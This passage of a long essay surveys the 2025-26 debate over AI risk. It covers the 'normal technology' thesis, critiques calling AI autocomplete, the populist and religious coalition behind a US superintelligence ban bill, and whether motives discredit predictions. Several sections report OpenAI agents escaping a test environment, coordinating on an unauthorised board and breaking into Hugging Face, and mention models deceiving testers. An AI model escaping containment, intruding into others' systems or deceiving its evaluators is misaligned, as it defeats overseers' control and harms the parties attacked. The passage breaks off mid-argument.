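Good and Bostrom assumed that a much more intelligent machine would end up in charge unless somebody found a way to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" obscures a step in this argument. In a passage quoted by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide it into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A chess program has enormous capability but no power beyond the board, and people decide what else to connect it to.

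Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines can leave people far behind at most tasks. Some tasks have a ceiling. Nobody, however clever, can predict next year's weather day by day. On other tasks, Narayanan argues, people's learning and tools limit them more than their brains do. Someone from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, though our biology is the same. AI is one of our tools, so we should compare an AI working alone with people working with AI. Chess is an awkward case, because a grandmaster now adds little to a good program, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble it.

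*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025 in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The methods, familiar from other software, include restricting what a system may do, monitoring it and being able to shut it off. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision, and Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator. He thinks that letting AIs own companies and hire and fire people would be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, even if the AIs were perfectly aligned. He wants laws to prevent this, and admits that passing them will be a political fight.

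The distinction between capability and power is useful, but it is weakest when the capability is breaking into computers. Agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had given them any power over those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the break-in is a reason to improve security, and that human hackers have always broken into computers. But OpenAI has more experience with such agents than almost anyone, so its failure to contain these counts against the claim that control isn't hard.

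### Resilience and non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor make arguments about the economy and about safety that overlap very little, and they accept that a reader can believe one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) that AI's effect on jobs and growth was normal so far but its dangers were not. He thought those dangers could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

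Narayanan and Kapoor replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for slow institutions to adopt it. Slow diffusion therefore gives no protection against misuse, and they rely instead on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

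The alternative is non-proliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. It was possible with nuclear weapons, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government serious about non-proliferation would have to license models and restrict what researchers publish and perhaps where they travel. The United States once treated encryption software similarly, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

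For computer security, resilience means paying people to report flaws, patching software faster and giving schools, hospitals and power grids the tools that technology companies already have. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker with good instructions still needs ingredients, equipment and practical skill.

This is a strong argument against relying on secrecy but a weaker one against delay, because if restrictions gain six months, defenders can use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that superintelligence would allow this. Resilience also requires a government that can pass budgets and coordinate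 agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government isn't known for this, but they think it should improve.

### "Spicy autocomplete"

Bender argues that a language model can't learn what words mean because it learns from text alone, and text is only the form of language. To know what "apple" means, a speaker has to connect the word with apples, and a system that has only seen words can't do so. Bender, Gebru and two colleagues called such a system a "stochastic parrot", because it produces plausible sequences as a parrot does, in a 2021 paper that other researchers have cited about 8,000 times. Doctorow similarly calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna call artificial intelligence "a con" that exists to make money for somebody.

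*The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans's article for the AI politics newsletter Transformer, describes how this view became the default in parts of the American left. Kagan-Kans found versions of it in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, and in a social media post with more than 70,000 likes. He thinks most people who repeat it mistake it for a finding about what AI can do, when Bender meant it as a claim about what meaning is. She wrote that such training "cannot in principle" teach meaning, so no improvement in the technology could disprove her claim.

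He offers several explanations for its spread. The technology industry had recently spent years promoting cryptocurrency and the metaverse. Its leaders are hard to believe because they are building AI while saying it might destroy the world. Researchers who expected rapid progress left universities for companies that could afford the computers, so people who listen mainly to academics hear mainly from doubters.

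Kagan-Kans argues that the left's dismissal of AI has ceded the subject to others. If AI is fake, nobody needs to regulate it or plan for mass unemployment, because the bubble will burst on its own. He writes that nearly everyone on the right, from accelerationists to Steve Bannon's anti-technology wing, agrees that the technology is real, and he finds more serious essays about it in conservative magazines than in left-wing ones. He compares the left's attitude to the way conservatives once dismissed climate change.

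He relies on selected quotations, which can show that the view is common in certain magazines but not how many people on the left hold it. He names important exceptions, including Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress on regulating AI. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* also ran a cover story that took the danger of extinction seriously. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* argues that a dangerous AI would be so valuable that unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

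Other writers were divided. Bracy, a progressive, agreed in *The Critics are Right* that her side risked losing the argument, while another reply was titled *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. In The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics*, a columnist compared left-wing talk about AI to "irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent theme". A historian who commented under Kagan-Kans's article thought he had misread the humanities, where the main worry is that students use AI before they have learned to think and write without it, a complaint that assumes AI works rather well.

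Kagan-Kans is also too quick to find a contradiction in Doctorow, who says both that AI can't do people's jobs and that bosses are replacing people with it. Both claims can be true, because managers can buy software that doesn't work, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis tool.

### What happened in 2026

The figures on adoption mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that there is a gap between invention and diffusion. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in just under five years, many of them lightly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use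 of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

These figures count against anyone who predicted that capable models would spread through the economy within a year or two. They don't refute people who expect superintelligence, because someone who thinks AI will soon improve itself and then transform everything also expects fairly ordinary business statistics until shortly before that happens.

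Narayanan and Kapoor have also looked at software engineers, who adopted AI earlier than almost anyone and face few legal barriers to using it. In an essay quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), they find enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of ability. Narayanan explains that writing code was only about a third of the job, and that engineers still need as long as before to decide what to build and take responsibility for it. He is less consistent about translators. In 2025 he and Kapoor listed them among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in his 2026 talk he said their employment had stayed more or less stable.

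Benchmark results are much harder to reconcile with the autocomplete view. In autumn 2025, *n+1* predicted that AI's rapid improvement would stall. In July 2025, the best model had scored about 5 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 per cent. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up. Benchmarks are a poor guide to economic value, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but a system that only rearranged old text should not do well on new problems.

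The autonomous incidents are harder still to reconcile with the view that AI is an ordinary technology. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two further incidents that came to light later, one involving the software library RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal.

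Bender can still say that none of these systems understands anything, because no benchmark measures understanding in her sense. But her claim then can't be used to predict what the systems will be able to do. If an agent breaks into a company's network, the breach is real whether or not the agent understands what a password is. It is a mistake to infer that a system can't do much because it doesn't understand, and Doctorow and the magazines make this inference more often than Bender's argument requires. Critics can still make a weaker version of the marketing charge, since companies can oversell a product that works.

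### How the authors have revised their view

Narayanan and Kapoor have softened their position somewhat. In May 2026, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They noted that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google hadn't released the code, but still counted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

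The bigger change concerns recursive self-improvement, the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to it, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By July 2026 Narayanan was describing it as achievable in the laboratory, and he now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some such discontinuity. He still isn't very worried about it. He expects self-improvement to work best where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, and to help less with creativity. Even if a machine redesigned itself overnight, new drugs would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

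His team has begun to test this by giving agents research questions from machine-learning papers that people had finished but not yet published. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two cases. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are very few, but they fit the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", though agents may become able to do it later.

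### Whether "normal" is a political word

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that "AI is normal technology" is a description of the present, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat AI. In their guide they go further and call it "as much a prescription as a prediction". They chose "normal" to oppose what they see as the exceptionalism of the superintelligence worldview, and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if readers had understood the point. They also describe both their position and the superintelligence position as worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and possibly values, which makes it hard to find a middle ground. They have since written a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent.

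By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, the view is close to an ideology in the descriptive sense, because it joins beliefs about how technology spreads to a preference for ordinary lawmaking over emergency powers. It is harder to show that the view is an ideology in the critical sense. AI companies gain from an argument against restricting their products, but Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency rules, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In a review on the website Jotwell, a legal scholar points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of present-day AI, such as deepfakes. The reviewer admires the phrase "normal technology" and expects people to misread it, though he or she thinks the misreading may be useful.

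Other readers think "normal" is the wrong word. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan seems to expect a gradual path to something like AGI over the next few decades. If machines can then do much of what people do, "normal" is an odd name for the result. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

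The view is also harder to test because it mixes prediction with prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people will probably keep control of AI, and that people must choose to. If a government hands important decisions to machines and regrets it, they can say that it ignored their advice. Their forecast about the speed of adoption is easier to test, because the Census Bureau will keep asking firms the same question about their use of AI.

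## The populist and religious case for human control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control of AI if they choose to. AI populists ask who makes that choice. Whether or not they expect superintelligence, they object first to a few companies deciding how the technology develops and keeping most of the profit. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has urged his party to become "AI populists". Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, quote his prediction that AI will turn "a few billionaires into trillionaires" and leave millions of Americans poorer, less safe and less free, all of which could happen without AI becoming more capable than it is today.

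Many religious critics also demand human control, but for a different reason. They believe people have a worth that no machine can acquire, however capable it becomes.

### What voters asked a candidate

A former congressman running again in Southside Virginia described the gap between experts and voters in an essay for The New Republic. When he was a visiting scholar at Stanford, conversations about AI started with "P(doom)", the probability a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe, and moved on to when superintelligence would arrive. He launched his campaign in December 2025 and decided to leave AI out of it for a few months and talk about groceries, rent and health care, but voters raised AI at every event in the first week.

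Parents asked how to protect their children from addiction and self-harm, and their own ageing parents from scams. Teachers wondered which skills were still worth teaching. Several pastors suggested that the devil was at work through AI. At one town hall, a third of the questions were about AI, and more than half were about either AI or data centres. Electricity is a large part of the worry about data centres. In September the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a bill to shield households from higher energy costs, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

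Some voters brought up extinction. A 73-year-old watermelon grower complained about the price of fertiliser and diesel, then added, "But what about these rogue bots? Seems like they might just kill us all." The candidate thinks the danger is real, but he also thinks safety researchers dwell on the risk they understand best and neglect the risks other people already live with. In his view, this has made it harder to build the coalition they need.

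He sums up what he heard as four demands, of which only the first depends on a forecast about very powerful machines. Nobody should risk human extinction by building a machine for private profit. AI products should be reasonably safe, the way lawnmowers are because their makers are liable for injuries. People should have a say in how technology enters their lives, including whether a data centre goes up nearby. And there should be jobs that pay enough to support a family.

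The essay is fair evidence that some voters raise AI unprompted. Its author had spent years looking for excuses to talk about AI, but he had decided not to bring it up this time. The essay is still a campaign document, and people who attend town halls are not a random sample, so it can't show how many voters do so or how they rank extinction against their electricity bills.

### Who decides and who gets paid

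In December 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, asked in a Senate speech whether Americans were comfortable with a few enormously wealthy men shaping the future "without any democratic input or oversight". Common Dreams reported the speech in *‘Who Will Be in Charge?’ Sanders Warns of AI Future*. Sanders also cited his own report, which estimated that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, including those of 40 per cent of registered nurses. Job losses on that scale would require far faster adoption of AI than the business surveys have found so far.

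Sanders's complaint about democratic input doesn't depend on any particular estimate of the risk. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and considers the benefits worth it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the number is much too low. A populist can accept the number and still object that the company has no right to take such a risk with other people's lives. This objection weakens as the risk shrinks, since people impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive. But they drive under laws that an elected legislature passed, and Sanders complains that Congress has passed hardly any for AI.

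The argument from consent also doesn't settle what the public should decide. Voters could choose to build superintelligence and share the proceeds. Sanders himself has proposed public ownership. In June 2026 he introduced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies*. He valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The fund would hold about $20,600 for each of roughly 340 million people, so it would need to earn nearly 5 per cent annually to cover those payments.

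This plan fits awkwardly with his later plan to ban superintelligence. AI companies' high valuations depend partly on investors expecting much more powerful systems, so a ban would probably shrink the fund. The government would also own half of the companies it was supposed to restrain, and would lose money whenever it stopped them from releasing a product.

### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

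On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump called AI's threat to humanity a hoax, nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human Assembly. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, which had published the Statement on Superintelligence a year earlier. The speakers and guests included clergy from several denominations, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Steve Bannon spoke immediately after Sanders.

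| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| **Complaint about the companies** | A few very rich people decide everything for profit, with almost no public input | Their leaders are arrogant, and have money and power but not the public's trust |
| **What he wants at home** | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Curbs on an industry that should not have "carte blanche" |
| **What he wants with China** | A treaty to pause advanced AI | Curbs on any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge, and no Chinese nationals in American laboratories |

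Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers," but he had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional prohibition. He was rejecting an unpopular label more than the policy usually associated with it.

Sanders's and Bannon's positions on China are hard to reconcile. Sanders compares a treaty on AI to the nuclear agreements that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), wants an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors would need to know a lot about the other country's data centres, and engineers from both countries would probably have to develop the methods together. Bannon's curbs on exchanging knowledge would make that harder. Sanders and Bannon have more in common on chips, because Sanders's bill lists export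 controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad. But Sanders wants those controls alongside international agreements, whereas Bannon wants to reduce contact between the American and Chinese industries.

### What the Sanders bill would prohibit

Sanders and Casar changed the central definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act between announcing it on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This describes AGI, and chatbots already match most people at a fairly broad range of tasks, so a strict judge might have applied this wording to products on sale.

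Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a version that covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This is much closer to what AI researchers mean by superintelligence, though it doesn't require the AI to exceed people by a wide margin.

Both versions add a second test, whether a system could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. The later one also mentions destroying humanity. A machine could meet this test without being smarter than people at most things, if it were good enough at hacking and biology. That makes sense for a law about danger. But regulators would have to judge from weaker evidence, because nobody can safely let a machine try to overthrow a government as a test.

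The bill therefore also targets warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists an AI system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar said the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement. Deception is the most troublesome of these characteristics. Amodei says current models can already deceive, so a literal reading of the bill could take today's leading models off the market.

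Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that this pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach that total in 29 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that threshold. The threshold is easy to check but would become a poorer guide to danger over time, because engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

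After the pause, a company would have to submit its plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals acting alone, and a company could lose its authorisation to operate. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Casar stressed that the bill would not affect other AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

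Some people who discuss the risk of extinction in their work have sided with the populists. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed Sanders's bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present course.

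The bill, which Landes lists as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, was still in committee in both chambers after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends. Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, has also called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban.

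A Democratic majority would help, but the sponsors would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House at the time, argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and that companies should police safety themselves. Casar replied that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take.

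### Human dignity

Pope Leo XIV, who published a letter on AI in 2026, had linked the technology to workers from the start of his papacy. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose letter *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers during the industrial revolution. He saw AI as part of a new one, with new dangers for human dignity, justice and labour.

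The Vatican had explained what it means by dignity a few months earlier, under Pope Francis, in the doctrinal note *Antiqua et nova* (2025). According to the note, God made human beings in his own image, so a person's worth doesn't depend on skill, intelligence or success, and it wouldn't fall even if a machine beat every human at every test. The note also treats human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, who has a body, lives with others and seeks the truth. A machine may perform particular tasks better than anyone without having intelligence in this sense.

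The note warns about a few powerful companies controlling AI and about weapons that could threaten human survival, but its account of dignity does not depend on how AI develops. The account therefore does not help predict what machines will do. Bender's claim that language models don't understand words does not help predict that either.

American evangelicals also start from the image of God but put more weight on responsibility. In *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention and its co-signers held that God gave humans moral agency and charge of the rest of creation, so people may use machines but may not hand their moral responsibility over to them. The signers expected AI to far surpass many human abilities but did not fear this, because they believed nothing people make can defeat God's plan or take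 humanity's place in it. Someone who accepts these principles has reason to oppose machines that make decisions for people, but also to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that everyone will die.

Other evangelicals have made a more conditional argument. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump, whom both had supported. They wanted rapid work on AI tools that cure diseases, but no autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Their request depends on a forecast that somebody might build such machines, since otherwise there would be no need to forbid them.

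The religious account of dignity can also lead to different economic policies from the populist one. Sanders asks how people without jobs will pay for food and housing, and a large enough dividend would solve that problem. Catholic teaching holds that people develop and contribute to their communities partly through work, so a pope could regard a generous income for the permanently unemployed as an injustice.

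### Whether the coalition could agree on a law

Critics of the alliance argue that its members share only an enemy and would split as soon as someone drafted a law. There was some evidence for this at the Assembly, where Sanders and Bannon condemned the same companies but WKAR found little sign that they agreed about how to regulate AI. Friendly groups have hesitated too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" than their ban.

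The organisers reply that people who start from their "common humanity" can build enough trust to solve problems together. In March they had issued 33 principles for a "pro-human" movement, under which humans must stay in charge of AI, people should keep their agency and liberty, and companies should answer for what their products do. Sanders, Bannon and a Southern Baptist could all accept these principles. That helps attract people to an event, but the principles don't settle whether to sign a treaty with China or whether a federal department should license AI models.

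A better defence is that a coalition doesn't need a shared programme if it can win one vote at a time. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, 40 state attorneys general opposed it and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. Senators who wanted strict rules voted with others who only wanted their own states to decide. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon likewise both oppose data centres.

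Both cases involved stopping a plan, which is easier than passing a law because people can oppose the same plan for different reasons. A new law has to name an agency, a penalty and a threshold, and each choice can lose supporters. The Senate vote created no safety rules, and Trump later signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states that regulate AI. The coalition may do best to begin with product liability and protections for children, because the parents at the Assembly, the candidate in Virginia and many conservatives already want them. Neither requires an agreement with China or a prediction about superintelligence, but for that reason neither would do much to prevent superintelligence.

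## Do motives and origins tell us whether a prediction is true?

Every camp in this debate can explain why the others believe what they do. Accelerationists say that companies warn of catastrophe to promote their products or to win rules that hurt competitors. Advocates of restraint suspect that industry pays for doubt and that greed explains optimism. Ideology critics make their four charges against the superintelligence story, which O'Sullivan traces to "particular corridors of power" instead of a scientific consensus. Some of these explanations may well be correct, but they explain what people say, and drawing conclusions from them about what machines will do requires a further argument.

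### When the origin of a belief matters

The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of judging a claim solely by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses people who object to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The objection fails because overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and researchers would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed.

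Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* comes close to the mistake of judging a prediction by its origins. It answers a call for a treaty against superintelligence partly by pointing out that everyone knows the story of runaway machines from science fiction. That may explain why the story feels familiar, but a familiar story can still come true, as journeys to the Moon did after Jules Verne wrote about them.

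Still, people constantly judge beliefs by their origins, often sensibly. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks what could make a belief reliable if not the process that produced it. We trust a chess computer's move without checking it because we know how the program searches for moves. *Debunking argument*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as an argument that uses a belief's origin to undermine its justification. Such an argument succeeds when the origin shows that the person would hold the belief whether or not it were true.

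Suppose a thermometer has jammed at 20 degrees. Someone who relied on it has lost their reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, but they haven't gained a reason to think it isn't. They should go back to whatever they thought before they looked, or find another thermometer. People who expose the motive behind a belief often forget this and treat the belief as false.

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes an argument's premises from its reasoning. The source of a premise can matter, especially if listeners can't check the premise themselves, but the source of the reasoning doesn't matter because anyone can check whether the conclusion follows. A reader can find the weak point in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without knowing anything about Good. But when a company reports that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the company's motives are relevant because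 outsiders mostly have to take its word.

The philosopher Josh May disagrees with writers and artists who attack AI, and in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* he suspects them of reasoning towards a conclusion they want. He accepts that this doesn't refute them and that he has to answer their arguments directly.

### Baum on politicised doubt

The tobacco industry is the best-known case in which motive discredited a belief. From the 1950s, cigarette companies argued that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, so governments should leave the product alone. Teagarden's *Merchants of Doubt* (2018) summarises the book of the same name by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, which describes how a handful of scientists helped delay action on second-hand smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Some of the doubt came through groups that looked independent,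 such as Citizens for Fire Safety, which chemical and tobacco companies created and partly funded, according to Scientific American's *What Can Be Done about Pseudoskepticism?*

In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether doubt about superintelligence could be used for political ends. He takes no side on whether the sceptics are right. In his terms, people who express intellectual scepticism want to understand the subject better, while people who express politicised scepticism have another aim, such as a weaker law. The same statement can serve both aims, so it is often hard to tell the two kinds apart from the words alone.

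A debunking argument is easier to make when private knowledge and public statements differ. Baum cites ExxonMobil, whose own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. The company professed doubt despite having the evidence, as a debunking argument requires.

Baum found nothing comparable for superintelligence in 2018. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and most argued politely in journals. He did find hints of other motives. AI researchers had made grand predictions before and suffered when these failed. After a critical report in 1973, for example, the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support for the field. Researchers who remembered such episodes had reason to play down superintelligence to protect their reputation and funding. Technology executives also had reason to play it down, to avoid regulation,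 and Baum named Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg among the doubters. He also suspected that the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the danger because it conflicted with his account of human progress.

This evidence is thin, as Baum partly admits. He knew of no documents about Pinker's motives, and he allowed that one observer's explanation of Zuckerberg's motives might be conjecture. He also cites a survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, only two of which dismissed concerns about the risks. Zuckerberg has since promised everyone a personal superintelligence. His doubt suited Facebook in 2018, when it was under pressure over fake news, and his enthusiasm suits Meta now that it sells AI. But the technology has also improved enormously since 2018, and an honest person might have changed his mind. Because the company's interests could explain both positions,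 they don't help us decide whether either was sincere.

Baum's most worrying argument is that politicised doubt would work well if an AI company tried it. Outside scientists studied whether tobacco caused cancer, but many of the people best qualified to judge the danger of AI are building it. Nobody can safely create a superintelligence to settle the question, and some of the companies involved run the search engines and social networks where people look for answers.

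He proposed that honest sceptics avoid events where somebody wants to use them as a political tool, that researchers work towards a consensus and publicise it, and that others press AI companies not to adopt the tobacco industry's methods. Anyone correcting a false claim, he advised, should start with the truth, warn readers before repeating the falsehood, and explain what really happened so that readers aren't left with a gap in their understanding. He also proposed basing policy on a balanced reading of current knowledge, since waiting for certainty could mean waiting too long.

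The advice on corrections draws on psychology experiments and would help any side of the debate. Seeking a consensus is harder, because Baum expects less agreement about superintelligence than about the climate. His warning against waiting is sound if the danger could be irreversible, but a sceptic can answer that the same argument would justify acting on almost any speculative danger. Baum's test of motive also applies to people who warn of the danger.

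### Politicised alarm and regulatory capture

Baum noted that a company might express concern for selfish reasons too. He compared this to greenwashing, in which polluters advertise their care for the environment. A company that seems responsible may persuade officials to let it write its own rules.

The Associated Press examined this possibility in a September 2026 report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In it, analysts and former government evaluators say that the companies seem to want public favour and control over their own safety rules, shortly before elections and stock-market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from weapons that already use AI to kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years. This helps its case a little, because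 a belief that came before the reward is harder to attribute to the reward. The timing still looks awkward, because both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares within one fortnight in June, as Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*.

Regulatory capture originally meant that an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees. In arguments about AI, it usually means that a leading company asks for rules its competitors can't afford to follow. Wilcox (2026) makes this charge against Anthropic in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*. He points to its lobbying for controls on chip exports, its suspicion of models that anyone can download, and its hiring of former Biden administration officials. He adds that one of Anthropic's early backers helps to fund journalism about AI, and that a communications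 firm sought interviews for Jacob Coxon after he resigned.

These facts show that Anthropic has interests and influence. A communications firm's work can explain why so many people heard Coxon's warning, but not why he gave up stock options to make it. The company's record also doesn't neatly fit the charge that it wants to burden small competitors with paperwork. A company with that aim should have welcomed strict AI bills, but the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Anthropic might still want a federal law of its own design and no state laws. We would learn more by comparing the clauses it supports with those it opposes than by comparing its speeches.

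Even if the charge is true, it is more relevant to whether the rule is justified than to whether the danger is real. A large airline might support safety inspections because they would ruin a smaller competitor, but badly maintained aircraft would still be dangerous.

Josh Hammer's column for the conservative site Townhall, published on 18 September 2026, shows how heavily people can rely on motive alone to judge a prediction. Hammer calls the alarm about AI a "moral panic" and likens it to the Salem witch trials and the restrictions of the COVID-19 pandemic. He accuses Elon Musk, who had backed a slowdown, of "anticompetitive regulatory capture", and he praises Trump for calling the danger a hoax. But he accepts some concerns, such as chatbots that tell teenagers how to harm themselves.

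We know the Salem trials were baseless because we have independent reasons to think that witchcraft doesn't work. Hammer needs a similar reason to think that AI can't escape human control, and he doesn't give one. He is right that majorities can be mistaken and that frightened people pass bad laws, but people can also be frightened of something real.

He also undermines his own case by saying that Altman and Amodei market their products so badly that Harvard Business School should teach it as a cautionary example. If their warnings really drive customers away, they have less reason to be insincere, and the warnings deserve more weight.

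### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a motive matters. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a laboratory has seen evidence of serious danger. A laboratory that has seen such evidence would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time. One that hasn't would still issue one 60 per cent of the time, because warnings attract attention and please officials.

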